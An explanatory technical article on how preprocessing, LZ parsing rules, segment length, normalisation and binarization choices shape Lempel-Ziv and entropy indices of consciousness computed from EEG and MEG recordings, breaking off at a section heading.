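# How Preprocessing and the Choice of Signals Affect Lempel-Ziv and Entropy Measures of Consciousness

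## What the indices measure and how a recording becomes a number

Lempel-Ziv complexity (LZ) counts the new patterns an algorithm finds as it works through a sequence of symbols. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced it in 1976 to study binary sequences, and their later versions became the basis of zip file compression. Neuroscientists apply it and several entropy measures to recordings of brain activity because the values drop in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. Many therefore use these values as indices of conscious level, meaning how conscious a person is at a given time. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, also list applications to coma, epilepsy, meditation and the psychedelic state. They doubt that all such states can be ranked on a single scale, because it is unclear in what sense deep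 sleep is more or less conscious than an absence seizure.

Researchers have to clean a brain recording, filter it, cut it into pieces and convert it into a sequence of symbols before any counting can start. Each of these steps has settings, and the series of steps and settings that turns a raw recording into one number is called a pipeline. Two laboratories with different pipelines can get different numbers from the same recording, so how useful the indices are depends partly on how much of a result comes from the brain rather than the settings.

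### Entropy, entropy rate and compression

Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, and a double-headed coin has zero because it always lands heads.

This quantity ignores the order of the samples. A coin that repeats its previous result nine times out of ten still gives half heads and half tails in the long run, so the entropy calculated from those proportions is 1 bit. Yet someone who saw the last toss can guess the next one correctly 90% of the time. The entropy rate accounts for this by measuring the average new information per sample, given all earlier samples. For this coin, it is about 0.47 bits per toss.

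Compression also gives an estimate of the entropy rate. On average, no method can store a thousand fair tosses in fewer than a thousand bits. For the coin with a memory, a good compressor needs only about 470, because long runs of the same face have short descriptions. An LZ algorithm exploits such repeats without prior knowledge of the coin. According to Ruffini's *Lempel-Ziv Complexity Reference* (2017), if the algorithm finds c patterns in a string of n symbols, the compressed string takes up roughly c log₂ c bits, and for a stationary source (one whose statistics do not drift) c log₂ c divided by n approaches the entropy rate as n grows. On a short string the estimate can be well off. *Estimating the entropy of binary time series* (2008) compares how fast the bias and variance of four LZ-based estimators shrink with more data.

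Many papers instead describe LZ as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease*, a simulation study of psychedelic effects on EEG, still introduces it this way. A short program can print as many digits of π as anyone wants, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but Ruffini points out that an LZ compressor will hardly shorten them. Zenil (2020) explains in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* that compressors of this family detect only statistical repetition. A low LZ value does prove that a string has a short description, but a string with a high value may still have been generated by some rule, which is why Ruffini calls the result an upper bound.

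Kolmogorov complexity is also difficult to compare across finite data. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change it by an additive constant. This constant is negligible for infinitely long strings but may not be for a few seconds of recording. Because it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of languages, *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity*, an online guide to the method, concludes that comparisons of Kolmogorov complexity estimated from finite data are essentially meaningless. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics*, call the Kolmogorov interpretation "brittle in theory" and treat LZ as an estimator of the entropy rate.

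von Wegner, Wiemers and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences*, take the other side and present entropy rate and LZ as practical routes to Kolmogorov complexity. The two camps disagree less than it seems. When a random process with computable probabilities generates the string, expected Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy agree up to a constant, as Zenil notes. They come apart when a hidden rule produces random-looking output, and that is the case LZ cannot detect. So the entropy-rate reading claims only what the count can deliver, though it brings its own assumption, that the statistics stay constant over the stretch of recording in question. Brain activity meets that condition only roughly.

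Under either interpretation, "complex" means close to random. Von Wegner and colleagues remark that electrical white noise is more complex by this standard than real brain activity. A noisy amplifier or a tense jaw muscle can therefore raise the score.

### What the instruments record

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltage between each scalp electrode and a reference electrode hundreds or thousands of times a second. Each electrode picks up the summed currents of very many neurons, blurred by the skull, so neighbouring electrodes record overlapping signals.

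Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors arranged around the head to record the weak magnetic fields that the same currents produce. The skull distorts these fields less than it distorts voltages. Researchers often estimate the activity of particular brain regions from the sensor readings, a step called source reconstruction.

Intracranial recording uses electrodes that surgeons place on or inside the brain, mostly in patients with epilepsy whose seizures they need to locate. The signals are local and comparatively clean, but surgeons choose the electrode sites for medical reasons, and researchers cannot record from healthy volunteers this way.

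All three methods yield time series, and the most common description of a time series is its power spectrum, which shows how much of the signal's variance lies at each frequency. EEG researchers conventionally divide the spectrum into bands: delta (1–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (13–30 Hz) and gamma (30–70 Hz). Large, slow delta waves appear in deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol. A signal made up mostly of slow waves changes little from one sample to the next and is easier to predict, so we should expect some connection between the spectrum and the entropy rate.

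### One pipeline from start to finish

*Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (Schartner, Seth and colleagues, 2015) is a good running example because it describes each step and later studies borrowed much of its method. Schartner and colleagues reanalysed recordings from an earlier experiment in which seven healthy volunteers received propofol. The experimenters had recorded 20 minutes of EEG in each of four states: wakeful rest, mild sedation with slowed responses to commands, unconsciousness (defined behaviourally, as no response to commands), and wakeful rest after recovery.

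The raw data came from 256 electrodes, each sampled 1000 times a second. Schartner and colleagues first inspected the recordings by eye, removed electrodes with bad signals throughout, cut out stretches with the large deflections typical of muscle movement, and joined the remaining pieces. They then used a notch filter, which suppresses a narrow range of frequencies, to remove mains interference at 50 and 100 Hz, and reduced the sampling rate to 250 Hz.

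The researchers then applied the surface Laplacian, which subtracts from each electrode's signal a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours' signals. This removes much of what the electrodes share because of the skull's blurring and leaves a more local signal. After removing linear trends and baseline offsets, they had 9 to 14 minutes of usable recording per person and state. They divided it into 10-second segments, about 60 on average, and computed one value for each segment.

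The main analysis used a subset of 25 electrodes. A clustering algorithm split the electrode positions into 25 groups of similar extent and picked the most central electrode in each, so that the subset covered the scalp evenly without manual selection.

The signal at each electrode was still a continuous voltage. Schartner and colleagues used the Hilbert transform to compute the signal's amplitude at every instant (roughly, the outline over its peaks). They took the mean amplitude over the segment as the threshold for that electrode and replaced each sample with 1 if its amplitude was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This step, called binarization, discards most of the information in the signal. LZ then estimates a property of the resulting string of ones and zeros.

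Each segment now formed a table of 25 rows and 2,500 columns. They read it column by column, taking all 25 electrodes at the first instant, then all 25 at the second, and so on, to produce a single string of 62,500 digits. The raw score is the number of distinct patterns that the LZ algorithm found in this string. The version that joins many channels in this way is called LZc.

By Ruffini's approximation, a random string of this length contains about 5,000 patterns of around 12 digits each. When the data are read by columns, 12 digits cover about half the electrodes at a single instant, so LZc mixes variety across the scalp with variety over time and no longer simply measures how predictable one signal is. A simulation in the same paper supports this. It started with 25 random channels and replaced one after another with a copy of the first. LZc fell steadily towards zero, although every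 channel on its own stayed fully random.

In the last step they normalised the raw count, meaning they divided it by a reference value, here the count for the same string with its digits shuffled. This puts the score on a scale from about 0 to 1. Ruffini shows that, for a single sequence, the ratio approximates the entropy rate divided by the ordinary entropy. The ratio would be 0.47 for the coin with a memory. The coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with no memory, would score 1, as a fair coin does, because the order of its flips has no pattern for shuffling to destroy.

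### The result, and two ways of expressing it

LZc was higher in wakeful rest than in unconsciousness in all seven people, and the difference was large in six of them. Scores under mild sedation mostly fell in between. The drop from wakefulness to mild sedation was large in four people, and the drop from mild sedation to unconsciousness was large in three. All the scores, including those from unconsciousness, were within 25% of the score for random input, so the differences between states cover only a small part of the scale.

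"Large" refers here to Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. For each person, Schartner and colleagues subtracted the mean score over the unconscious segments from the mean over the awake segments, then divided by the pooled standard deviation of the segments. A d above 0.8 counts as large by convention, but the two sets of scores can still overlap considerably. If both follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly picked awake segment outscores a randomly picked unconscious one about 71% of the time at a d of 0.8, and 92% of the time at a d of 2. Anything that reduces the standard deviation, such as using longer segments, can raise d without changing the means.

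The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures how well a score separates two classes, here awake and unconscious. Scores above a chosen cut-off are classed as awake. The hit rate is the proportion of awake scores above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of unconscious scores above it. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a random awake score exceeds a random unconscious one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means perfect separation. An area of 0 also means perfect separation, but with the unconscious scores higher. The share of power in the delta band had an area close to 0 because it rises under propofol.

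Schartner and colleagues computed the area under the ROC curve from one mean score per person and state. When LZc was used to distinguish awake from unconscious, the area was close to the maximum. But seven people give only 49 pairs of scores to compare, so one pair in the wrong order lowers the area by 0.02, and a near-perfect value is weak evidence of how well LZc would perform in a larger group of new patients.

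### The choices along the way

Almost every step has been done differently in other studies. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* covers volunteers on ketamine, LSD or psilocybin, *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* covers sleepers, and *Multidimensional EEG mechanisms and explainable prediction of responsiveness to posterior parietal HD-tDCS* covers patients with lasting disorders of consciousness who received electrical stimulation through the scalp. The second setting in each row below comes from these papers or from the LSD recordings of Mediano and colleagues.

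| Step | Schartner and colleagues (2015) | A different published setting |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity recorded | Scalp voltage at 25 of 256 electrodes, after a surface Laplacian | MEG, reconstructed at 90 brain regions (Mediano and colleagues) |
| Frequency filter | Notch at 50 and 100 Hz | Low-pass at 100 Hz (Mediano and colleagues) |
| Samples per channel in a segment | 2,500 (10 s at 250 Hz) | 1,200 (2 s at 600 Hz) (*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*); 500 from a 5 s segment (*Multidimensional EEG mechanisms*) |
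| What the threshold applies to | Hilbert amplitude | The signal itself (Mediano and colleagues) |
| Threshold | Mean | Median (*Caffeine*) |
| LZ algorithm | Dictionary-based version | The 1976 version (Mediano and colleagues) |
| Normalisation | Count for a shuffled copy | A formula based on string length (*Caffeine*) |

Two options at each of these seven steps make 128 possible pipelines, not counting choices about artefact rejection or the number of electrodes. Schartner and colleagues varied several settings and report broadly the same contrast between waking and anaesthesia.

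Whether a finding survives a change of pipeline depends on what has to stay the same. The strictest requirement is that the absolute value does not change, but it usually will. For example, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), an LZ measure of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, gives much lower values under propofol than LZc does. Schartner and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a step that sorts the channels by their level of activation before the count.

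Preprocessing affects the ordering of states less readily than it affects the scores themselves. If a new normalisation multiplies every score by the same factor, waking still scores above anaesthesia, and d and the ROC area do not change. A new filter is more likely to alter these results, because waking and anaesthetised brains have different spectra and the filter may remove more of the signal from one than from the other.

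A doctor with an unresponsive patient needs a fixed cut-off that works on people whose data were not used to set it. Scores must therefore be comparable across both people and pipelines. The ROC area does not measure this comparability. If a new setting lowers every score by 0.1, the area stays the same, but the old cut-off misclassifies people. Schartner and colleagues could separate waking from unconsciousness in all seven volunteers with a single cut-off, but they chose it using those same volunteers' scores.

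Earlier results are mixed. In the first PCI study, Casali and colleagues (2013) found a single threshold that separated every conscious subject from every unconscious one. Sitt and colleagues (2014) applied entropy and LZ measures to brain responses to sounds in patients with disorders of consciousness. They found that values rose with the diagnosed level of consciousness, but found no threshold that held across patients.

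## The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, segment length and normalisation

A cut-off can work in more than one hospital only if everyone counts patterns in the same way. Several algorithms are called Lempel-Ziv, and they find different numbers of patterns in the same string. The score also depends on the length of the string and on the reference value that researchers divide the count by.

### Two rules for cutting up a string

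Lempel and Ziv published two rules for splitting a string into phrases, one in 1976 and the other in 1978. Both work from left to right and end a phrase as soon as it is new. Under the 1976 rule, a phrase is new if it has not occurred anywhere in the string so far, while under the 1978 rule it is new if it differs from every earlier phrase.

The 1976 rule cuts the 16-digit string 0001101001000101 into six phrases:

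| Phrase | Digits | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing comes before the first digit |
| 001 | 2–4 | 00 occurs at digits 1–2, but 001 has not occurred |
| 10 | 5–6 | 1 occurs at digit 4, but 10 has not occurred |
| 100 | 7–9 | 10 occurs at digits 5–6, but 100 has not occurred |
| 1000 | 10–13 | 100 occurs at digits 7–9, but 1000 has not occurred |
| 101 | 14–16 | 101 occurs at digits 5–7, but the string has run out |

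In the second phrase, 00 counts as a repeat even though the earlier copy overlaps it. Allowing this overlap means a single phrase can cover a run of zeros of any length. The last phrase is not new, but it still adds one to the count.

The 1978 rule gives seven phrases: 0·00·1·10·100·1000·101. It keeps a list of phrases and compares new digits only with that list, not with the rest of the earlier string. After the opening 0, the next phrase is 00, because the list contains only 0. The 1 at digit 4 is the third phrase. The final 101 counts as new because its earlier occurrence spans two phrases and so never entered the list.

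Ruffini's published code uses a third rule, LZW, a 1984 variant of the 1978 method. Its list starts with 0 and 1. At each step, LZW finds the longest phrase in the list that matches the next digits of the string. It adds that phrase plus the following digit to the list, but begins the next phrase at that digit. LZW cuts the same string into ten pieces.

It is not always clear which rule a program applies. *Short study of the Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a public notebook with Python code, cites the 1976 paper. Its explanation gives a complexity of 6 for an example string, but its code splits the same string into 8 phrases, which is the count under the 1978 rule.

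*When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* reports that all these versions, suitably scaled, converge to the entropy rate on a long enough string, and that in its writers' experience the 1976 version converges faster. The difference can be large. Suppose a dead electrode's signal becomes a string of 2,500 zeros, which is 10 seconds at 250 Hz. The entropy rate is zero. The 1976 rule splits the string into two phrases, a single 0 and then all the rest. The 1978 rule lengthens its phrases one digit at a time (0, 00, 000 and so on), which produces 71 phrases.

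### Why short strings score too high

The most common reference value is N/log₂ N, where N is the number of digits. For the 16-digit string, this value is 16/4 = 4, so the "normalised" score is 1.5 under the 1976 rule and 1.75 under the 1978 rule. Neither can be an entropy rate, because a binary digit carries at most 1 bit.

The reference value comes from a theorem of Ziv's. For a stationary source whose long-run statistics are the same in every string it produces, the phrase count divided by N/log₂ N approaches the entropy rate as N grows. Roughly, this is because there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of k digits, but a random string of N digits contains only about N of them. The shortest pattern that has not yet occurred is therefore about log₂ N digits long, and phrases of that length divide the string into about N/log₂ N pieces. A more predictable string has longer repeats, so it has fewer phrases.

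The score is log₂ N divided by the average phrase length. Early phrases are short because there is little earlier material to match, and they pull the average down. In the worked string, the average is 16/6, or about 2.7 digits, whereas a score of 1 would require an average of 4. The effect of the early phrases shrinks slowly as the string gets longer. For the 1978 rule, the general guarantee is that the excess falls in proportion to 1/log N, and at that rate halving it requires squaring the length of the string.

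Many papers call N/log₂ N the maximum possible count. Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, describe it as a practical upper bound that keeps scores between 0 and 1. The bound that Lempel and Ziv actually proved is looser:

count < N / [(1 − ε) log₂ N], where ε = 2(1 + log₂ log₂ 2N) / log₂ N.

The simpler formula treats ε as zero. Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, calculate that ε is still 0.1 for binary strings of 4 × 10⁵⁰ digits, which is far longer than any recording. At 2,500 digits ε is about 0.82, which makes the proven upper bound 5.5 times N/log₂ N. Below about 360 digits ε exceeds 1, and the formula that includes ε gives no upper bound.

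Typical strings stay well under these ceilings, so simulations give a better estimate of the error. Estevez-Rams and colleagues generated strings of 100,000 digits from sources with known entropy rates and averaged the scores of 50 strings per source. A fair coin scored 1.017 (true value 1). The logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences, scored 0.64 at one setting (true value 0.58) and 0.29 at another (true value 0.26), which is 10% and 12% too high. A coin that comes up heads once in 64 tosses scored 8.5% too low. The error therefore depends on the source as well as the length, so no single correction factor removes it.

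Montoya and colleagues ran a similar test on binary sequences in which each digit tends to repeat the one before. The range of repeat probabilities they used includes that of the coin from the previous section, which repeats its last result nine times out of ten. The scores ranked the sequences in the same order as their entropy rates but were always higher than those rates.

Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues are more optimistic in *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026). In their simulations of three simple sources, the estimates follow the general trend at 256 digits and, above 1,000 digits, are almost indistinguishable from the exact values. *Lempel-Ziv complexity analysis of one dimensional cellular automata* (2015) cites work by Lesne and colleagues that found good agreement from 2,000 digits, though it used at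 least 10,000 for its own simulations. These results support using short strings to rank sources whose entropy rates differ substantially, but they are weaker support for the absolute values. The estimate for the logistic map was still about 10% off at 100,000 digits, and brain signals are less tidy than any of these sources.

Averaging over segments reduces the random error of the score but not its bias, because every segment of the same length has the same bias. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues reproduce a formula by Amigó and Kennel for the random error: σs^(3/2)/√(N log₂ N), where s is the score, σ is the standard deviation of the phrase lengths and N is the number of digits in the segment. As an illustration, a score of 0.5 and a σ of 2 digits give a random error of about 0.016 for 250 digits and 0.004 for 2,500. Averaging 60 independent segments makes this error nearly eight times smaller.

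### What to divide by

Dividing by N alone gives the number of phrases per digit. This number falls as the string gets longer, even if the source does not change, because phrases get longer too. Thai changed the divisor in *calc_lz_complexity*, a downloadable MATLAB function, from N to N/log₂ N between versions. For a string of 2,500 digits, this change multiplies the score for the same phrase count by about 11.

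Dividing by N/log₂ N removes most of the dependence on length in long strings but leaves the bias in short ones. It also doesn't correct for the proportion of ones. *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* points out that the formula implicitly assumes a Shannon entropy of 1 bit per digit, which requires equal numbers of zeros and ones. A string with few ones therefore gets a low score even if their order is random.

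One remedy is to multiply the reference value by H₀, the Shannon entropy calculated from the proportion of ones. The example string has six ones in 16 digits, so H₀ is 0.95 and the reference drops from 4 to 3.8, which raises the score from 1.5 to 1.57. This corrects for the proportion of ones but not for the shortness of the string.

Shuffling the digits and counting again partly corrects for both, since the shuffled copy has the same length and number of ones. Ruffini treats this as essentially equivalent to the H₀ correction, which is true for long strings, but a single shuffle of a short string is a noisy reference. Rearranging the 16 digits as 0100110001001010 gives seven phrases under the 1976 rule and a score of 0.86, while 1001000110100010 gives six phrases and a score of 1. In Schartner and colleagues' strings of 62,500 digits, the count varied by less than 0.002% across 50 shuffles.

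Estevez-Rams and colleagues propose another reference, a string built to have the highest possible count for its length. They build it by going through all short patterns in order and adding each one that makes a new phrase. Scores then cannot exceed 1, as they can when the reference is a random string, because random strings fall short of the maximum. This also means that a string produced by a simple deterministic procedure scores higher than a series of coin tosses.

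The table shows how sequences of independent coin tosses, with different chances of heads, score against four references. The N/log₂ N and maximum-count scores come from simulations of 100,000-digit sequences by Estevez-Rams and colleagues. The H₀ row is calculated from these scores, and the last row follows because shuffling does not change the statistics of independent tosses.

| | Heads 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 64 |
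|---|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy rate | 1 | 0.811 | 0.337 | 0.116 |
| Count ÷ (N/log₂ N) | 1.017 | 0.814 | 0.323 | 0.106 |
| Count ÷ maximum count | 0.88 | 0.704 | 0.280 | 0.092 |
| Count ÷ (H₀N/log₂ N) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Count ÷ shuffled count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a fixed length, N/log₂ N and the maximum count are both constants, so switching from one to the other only rescales every score, here by about 0.865. Normalising by H₀ or a shuffled copy can change the order of two states and the effect size between them, because the proportion of ones differs between recordings. Suppose an anaesthetic only made a signal spend less time above the threshold. The signal's score would fall if normalised by N/log₂ N, but might not if normalised by a shuffled copy. A threshold at the median removes this disagreement because it makes half the digits ones.

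Shuffling corrects for the bias of a random string, but the bias of a structured string can be larger. If we divide the logistic map's score of 0.64 by the fair coin's 1.017, we get 0.63, still well above the true 0.58. In the extreme case of the dead electrode, shuffling leaves the 2,500 zeros unchanged, so this silent channel would score 1, the value for pure noise. Surrogates that preserve the power spectrum control for more than the proportion of ones.

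### When two studies' values are comparable

Researchers can compare values from two studies directly if both used the same parsing rule, the same number of digits per string and the same reference. Ruffini advises keeping string length constant across datasets. This length is measured in digits, and a segment that lasts more seconds can contain fewer digits, as in two of the studies in the previous section's table.

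If the studies differ only in the reference, scores are easy to convert when both references depend only on length. For example, multiplying a count divided by N by log₂ N gives the count divided by N/log₂ N. Converting a shuffled score also requires the shuffled count, which papers may not report. If the rule or the length differs, the bias differs too, and the only safe way to compare the studies is to recompute the scores from the recordings.

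Schartner and colleagues say they chose the shuffled reference over N/log₂ N so that the same input in random order would score exactly 1. For their 62,500 digits, N/log₂ N is about 3,900, whereas the approximation in the previous section gives about 5,000 phrases for a random string. Random input would therefore have scored nearly 1.3 with N/log₂ N as the reference. Two papers' values could differ by that much solely because they used different divisors.

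### Segment length and the contrast between states

Schartner and colleagues repeated their comparison of waking and propofol anaesthesia with segments of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 seconds. The results were broadly the same at nearly all lengths, except in one of the seven volunteers, whose LZc was significantly higher in waking only with segments of 2 seconds or more. This volunteer was also the only one without a large effect in the main analysis. Schartner and colleagues also tested several implementations of the algorithm and got nearly identical results.

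The contrast between the two states can remain roughly accurate because their strings are the same length and so have a similar bias. For example, the two settings of the logistic map have true entropy rates of 0.58 and 0.26, a ratio of 2.24. Their scores are both too high, but the ratio between the scores is 2.19, so a reader could still tell which setting was less predictable, and by roughly what factor.

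This works less well for sources that differ in kind. The coin with heads once in 16 tosses has a true entropy rate 0.078 above that of the more predictable logistic map. At a length of 100,000 digits, the coin's score is too low and the map's is too high, so the measured gap is only 0.031. Waking and anaesthetised EEG also differ in kind to some degree, since slow waves dominate only the anaesthetised signal. Such distortion may hide a small difference between them, though a large one will probably still show.

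Schartner and colleagues' check is also weak evidence about single-channel LZ, because it combined 25 channels into one string. Even a 0.2-second segment had 1,250 digits, and a 20-second segment had 125,000. A single channel would provide just 50 digits in 0.2 seconds. One volunteer's difference appeared only in segments of at least 2 seconds, possibly because a slow wave at 1 Hz takes a full second, so a very short segment contains only a fraction of it.

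### Drift in long segments

Ruffini recommends using the longest possible strings, which reduces the bias. But the entropy-rate interpretation requires a segment's statistics to stay constant, and this is less likely in longer segments because people get drowsy, drug levels change, and electrodes shift or dry out.

If a signal drifts upwards past a fixed threshold, 10% of the digits might be ones in the first half of the segment and 90% in the second, with the digits independent within each half. Half of all the digits are then ones, so neither H₀ nor a shuffled copy shows anything unusual. Yet the score approaches 0.47 as the string grows, because each half behaves like a biased coin with that entropy rate. The coin that repeats its previous result nine times out of ten has the same entropy rate, although its statistics never change. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a drifting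 signal from one with memory, and if a recording drifts more in one state than in another, the scores could show a spurious difference between the states.

Removing linear trends, as Schartner and colleagues did, helps with this kind of steady drift but not with changes in the signal's rhythm or variability. Their artefact removal may have added to the problem, since some segments may join stretches recorded further apart. According to Montoya and colleagues, EEG segments usually last 1 to 10 seconds, which at 250 Hz is 250 to 2,500 digits per channel. At these lengths, drift is limited but the bias is still considerable.

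## Turning a continuous signal into symbols

The counts in the previous section all started from a string of zeros and ones, but a recording is a series of voltages. Researchers convert voltages into symbols in several ways, and their choice affects both the LZ value and which feature of the signal that value reflects.

The table shows the symbols that four rules produce from ten successive voltages (1, 5, 9, 7, 8, 3, −4, −6, −5 and −2 µV), and from the same voltages after an artefact changes the 9 to 90.

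| Rule | Clean data | With the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if above the mean | 0111110000 | 0010000000 |
| 1 if above the median | 0111110000 | 0111110000 |
| 0, 1 or 2 for the lower, middle or upper third of the range | 1222210000 | 0020000000 |
| 1 if higher than the previous sample | 110100011 | 110100011 |

The mean is 1.6 µV and the median 2 µV, so both thresholds give the same string on clean data. The artefact raises the mean to 9.7 µV, higher than all the other samples, but does not move the median. It also stretches the range, so all the other samples fall into the lowest third. The string made by comparing each sample with the previous one stays the same, because that method ignores the size of the jump.

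### What a threshold discards

Thresholding records only when the signal crosses one level. The mean and median strings therefore do not show the dip from 9 to 7 µV and the rise back to 8 µV. Both strings would also stay the same if all ten voltages were multiplied by 100.

Aboy, Hornero and colleagues (2006), in *Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure*, used simulated signals to test what LZ responds to. White noise scored about 1 regardless of its power or whether its values followed a bell curve or a flat distribution. Noise limited to narrower frequency ranges scored about 0.8 and 0.5. They concluded that LZ mainly measures bandwidth, the range of frequencies in a signal. They also reported that LZ does not respond to the number of harmonics (the faster components that give a repeating wave its shape) or to changes in a wave's amplitude.

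Balasubramanian, Prabhu and Nagaraj (2013), in *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'*, objected that the test signals could not have shown such a response. After a median cut, the signals with extra harmonics gave the same zeros and ones as a pure sine wave. They built another signal with the same numbers of harmonics but different amplitudes, so that the harmonics changed the string, and LZ rose with each addition. LZ also rose when they built a signal in which amplitude changes altered the string. The two sets of results are compatible, because a harmonic affects binary LZ only if it adds or moves a threshold crossing, but the general claim that LZ does not respond to harmonics is wrong.

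### Voltage or amplitude

Schartner and colleagues applied their threshold to the Hilbert amplitude, while Mediano and colleagues applied theirs to the signal itself. Both groups call the result Lempel-Ziv complexity, although the amplitude and the signal are different observables.

Suppose a 10 Hz alpha rhythm grows and fades once a second. The voltage crosses its mean about 20 times a second, as it would if the rhythm were steady. The amplitude crosses its mean only twice a second, once when the rhythm grows and once when it fades. If the rhythm keeps a constant amplitude while its frequency varies, the voltage string becomes less regular, but the amplitude barely changes. LZ computed from the voltage and LZ computed from the amplitude can therefore change independently in the same recording.

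They also give different results for white noise. The Hilbert amplitude at each instant depends partly on the neighbouring samples, so the amplitude of white noise is not white. The squared amplitude has a correlation of about 0.41 between consecutive samples. A single channel of white noise would therefore score below 1 with an amplitude threshold, even after shuffle normalisation.

Baseline subtraction also affects what the symbols represent. If an electrode has a constant offset much larger than its fluctuations, its Hilbert amplitude is nearly the offset plus the voltage, so a threshold on the amplitude is effectively a threshold on the voltage. Schartner and colleagues subtracted the baseline first, so their amplitudes do describe the envelope. A laboratory that copied their code but skipped this step could be measuring the voltage instead.

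### The proportion of ones

The threshold determines the proportion p of ones, and the entropy rate cannot exceed the Shannon entropy of a coin with that bias. This maximum is 1 bit per digit at p = 0.5, 0.72 at p = 0.2 and 0.47 at p = 0.1.

When the mean is the threshold, one artefact can lower the score of a whole segment. For example, 10 seconds of EEG at 250 Hz might have values that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 µV. If a loose electrode pushes half a second of that signal to 200 µV, the artefact covers 5% of the samples and raises the mean to 10 µV. About 16% of the ordinary samples still exceed the mean, and together with the artefact they make 20% of the digits ones. The limit then drops from 1 bit to 0.72. The median, by contrast, moves by less than 1 µV.

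Dividing a score only by N/log₂ N does not correct for any of this loss. Shuffle normalisation compensates for the proportion of ones, but it cannot restore the crossings that the raised threshold misses. Aboy and colleagues note that researchers usually choose the median because outliers hardly affect it. That reasoning is sound, but their study did not test it, because they did not compare thresholds and their only real recordings were of pressure inside the skull.

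Thresholding the Hilbert amplitude at its mean does little harm on clean data. If the voltages follow a bell curve, about 46% of the amplitudes exceed their mean, which gives a limit of 0.99 bits. A large artefact raises this threshold too.

### How binarization weakens correlation

Successive EEG samples usually resemble each other. The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each sample and the next, measures how closely. Binarization lowers it. For a Gaussian signal (one whose samples jointly follow a normal distribution) binarized at its mean, the arcsine law gives the digits' lag-1 autocorrelation as (2/π) arcsin ρ, where ρ is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the voltages. A correlation of 0.9 becomes about 0.71.

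The law follows from geometry. Two voltages with correlation ρ behave like the positions of one random point along two axes that meet at an angle of arccos ρ. They fall on opposite sides of the mean when the point lies in either of two wedges, which together take up a fraction (arccos ρ)/π of the circle. This fraction is the chance q that the next digit differs from the current one. For a string with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − 2q, which gives the arcsine formula.

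Montoya and colleagues give the entropy rate of a balanced binary sequence in which each digit depends only on the one before it: −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). In a binarized Gaussian signal, each digit generally depends on earlier digits too, so the formula gives an upper limit for EEG-like signals. The table combines this formula with the arcsine law.

| Correlation between successive voltages | Correlation between successive digits | Chance that the next digit differs | Upper limit on entropy rate (bits per digit) |
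|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.918 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.594 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.472 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.265 |

The row for 0.95 matches the coin that repeats its last result nine times out of ten. Putting a voltage correlation of 0.9 into the formula of Montoya and colleagues without the arcsine step gives 0.29 bits, about half the correct limit.

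The limit changes fastest when the correlation is close to 1, so weak noise can have a large effect on a smooth signal. Adding white noise with 1% of the signal's variance lowers a correlation of 0.99 to 0.98 but raises the limit by more than a quarter, from 0.265 to 0.341 bits, because the noise makes a slow wave cross the threshold several times where it would otherwise cross once.

### Thresholds for each segment, and drift

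Most of the studies described so far compute a new threshold for each segment, which removes differences in overall amplitude. If slow waves double the amplitude of the EEG, the threshold also doubles, so the proportion of ones stays the same.

A fixed threshold would make the score depend on amplitude. For example, researchers could set the threshold at the mean Hilbert amplitude in wakefulness and keep it there under anaesthesia. If the amplitude then doubled, 82% of the samples would exceed the threshold and the limit would fall from 0.99 to 0.68 bits, even if the signal's rhythm had not changed. Casali and colleagues used an external reference for PCI because they wanted to know which activity rose above its level before the magnetic pulse. Spontaneous EEG has no such baseline, and Schartner and colleagues consider a fixed absolute threshold inapplicable.

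Using a separate threshold for each segment can make a channel with no brain signal look active. An electrode that has lost the brain signal but still records faint amplifier noise will have about half its samples above the median, and it may score close to 1. Researchers have to find such channels before binarization because they can't be identified from the binary string.

Drift within a segment can lower the score even with a median threshold. Subtracting a straight line corrects steady drift, but curved drift requires a high-pass filter, which also removes slow brain activity.

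### More than two symbols

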